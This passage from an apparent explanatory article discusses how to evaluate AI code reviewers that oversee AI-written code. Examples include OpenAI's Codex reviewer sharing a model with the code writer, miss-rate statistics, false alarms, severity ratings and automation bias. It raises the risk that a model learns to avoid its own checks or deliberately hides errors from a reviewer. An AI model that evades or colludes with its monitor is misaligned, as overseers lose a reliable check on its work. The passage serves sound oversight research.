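OpenAI's deployed code reviewer uses the same underlying model as its code writer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the model could learn to avoid its own checks. They cannot measure this directly, so they compare how developers respond to the reviewer's comments. Developers changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on human-written ones. The company considers these rates close enough to suggest that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's code.

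Those percentages leave out bugs that the reviewer never mentioned. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on known bugs, and it found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in Codex's code. Codex's bugs may be harder to find, but a weakness shared by Codex and the reviewer would produce the same result. The known bugs came from an earlier OpenAI reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed, so the test couldn't include bugs that both versions of the reviewer overlooked.

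### What an evaluation of an overseer should report

An evaluation of an overseer should first measure how often the overseer misses patches that are known to be wrong, including some that passed the project's tests. This takes many wrong patches, because a reviewer that catches all n of them could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would therefore take about 60 wrong patches without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% would take about 300. Shen and colleagues' 55 were enough to show a serious problem, but even catching all of them couldn't have established that a reviewer was safe.

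The evaluation should report the false-alarm rate on correct patches separately, so that a project can combine the two rates with its own share of wrong patches, as in the 1,000-patch example. Evaluators have to check the patches labelled correct as thoroughly as those labelled wrong, or the reviewer will be penalized for finding real bugs, as Farrag's was.

Researchers should also report how serious the missed errors were. Two reviewers could each miss 10 of the 50 wrong patches, but one might miss misspelled error messages and the other bugs that corrupt the address book. Severity ratings also help with disputed labels. In Farrag's experiment, 29 of the disputed programs failed only at extreme numerical values. Counting them as correct raises the false alarm rates from 3.7% and 5.9% to 5.0% and 8.7%. A severity rating would let researchers record these failures as minor faults instead of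 having to label the programs "correct" or "wrong".

The severity ratings shouldn't come from the reviewer being tested. In Song's experiment, models from other companies labelled 70% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 55% of the findings that matched no planted error. The reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study also approved many patches after describing the defect that made them wrong.

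Testing whether a reviewer is independent of the writer requires separate results for each pair of writer and reviewer, like those for the contest solutions. If a project uses two reviewers, the evaluation should report how many wrong patches both approve, because this number can't be calculated from their separate miss rates. Even if a reviewer catches many honest mistakes, that doesn't show it would catch errors a writer has deliberately hidden.

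Finally, the evaluation should measure what people do with the review. Trusting AI too much can make people check less carefully, a tendency that *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* calls automation bias. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

Suppose a maintainer working alone would catch 30 of the 50 wrong patches, the same number as Reviewer B. If B reviews the patches first, 20 wrong ones remain. A maintainer who reads these as carefully as before might catch another 12, leaving 8. But if the maintainer trusts B's approval and merges them unread, all 20 get through, as many as without B, so the review saves time but doesn't make the project safer.

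Reviewer A could also lose its advantage through its mistaken objections. They make up 95 of its 135 objections, so a maintainer may start to dismiss all of them quickly. If the maintainer wrongly dismisses a quarter of the 40 correct ones, A stops only 30 wrong patches, no more than B.

A useful comment can also fail to change the outcome when another agent wrote the patch. Shakhabov (2026), in *Autonomous Code Review*, had models from OpenAI and Anthropic write patches for 12 GitHub issues and review each other's work. The model that wrote the patch then decided which comments to act on. In the 40 runs that finished, 4 patches passed the hidden tests before the review and the same 4 passed afterwards. This is weak evidence about AI review in general, because the reviewer couldn't run or open anything and most tasks gave the model writing the patch only the issue's title. But the experiment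 measured the final result rather than just counting good comments.

None of these experiments measured whether people merged fewer wrong patches because of an AI review. The CriticGPT experiments came closest, but they assessed the critiques people wrote with its help. To measure this, researchers could give maintainers a mixture of wrong and correct patches, attach an AI review to a random half, and count how many of each kind they merge with and without a review.
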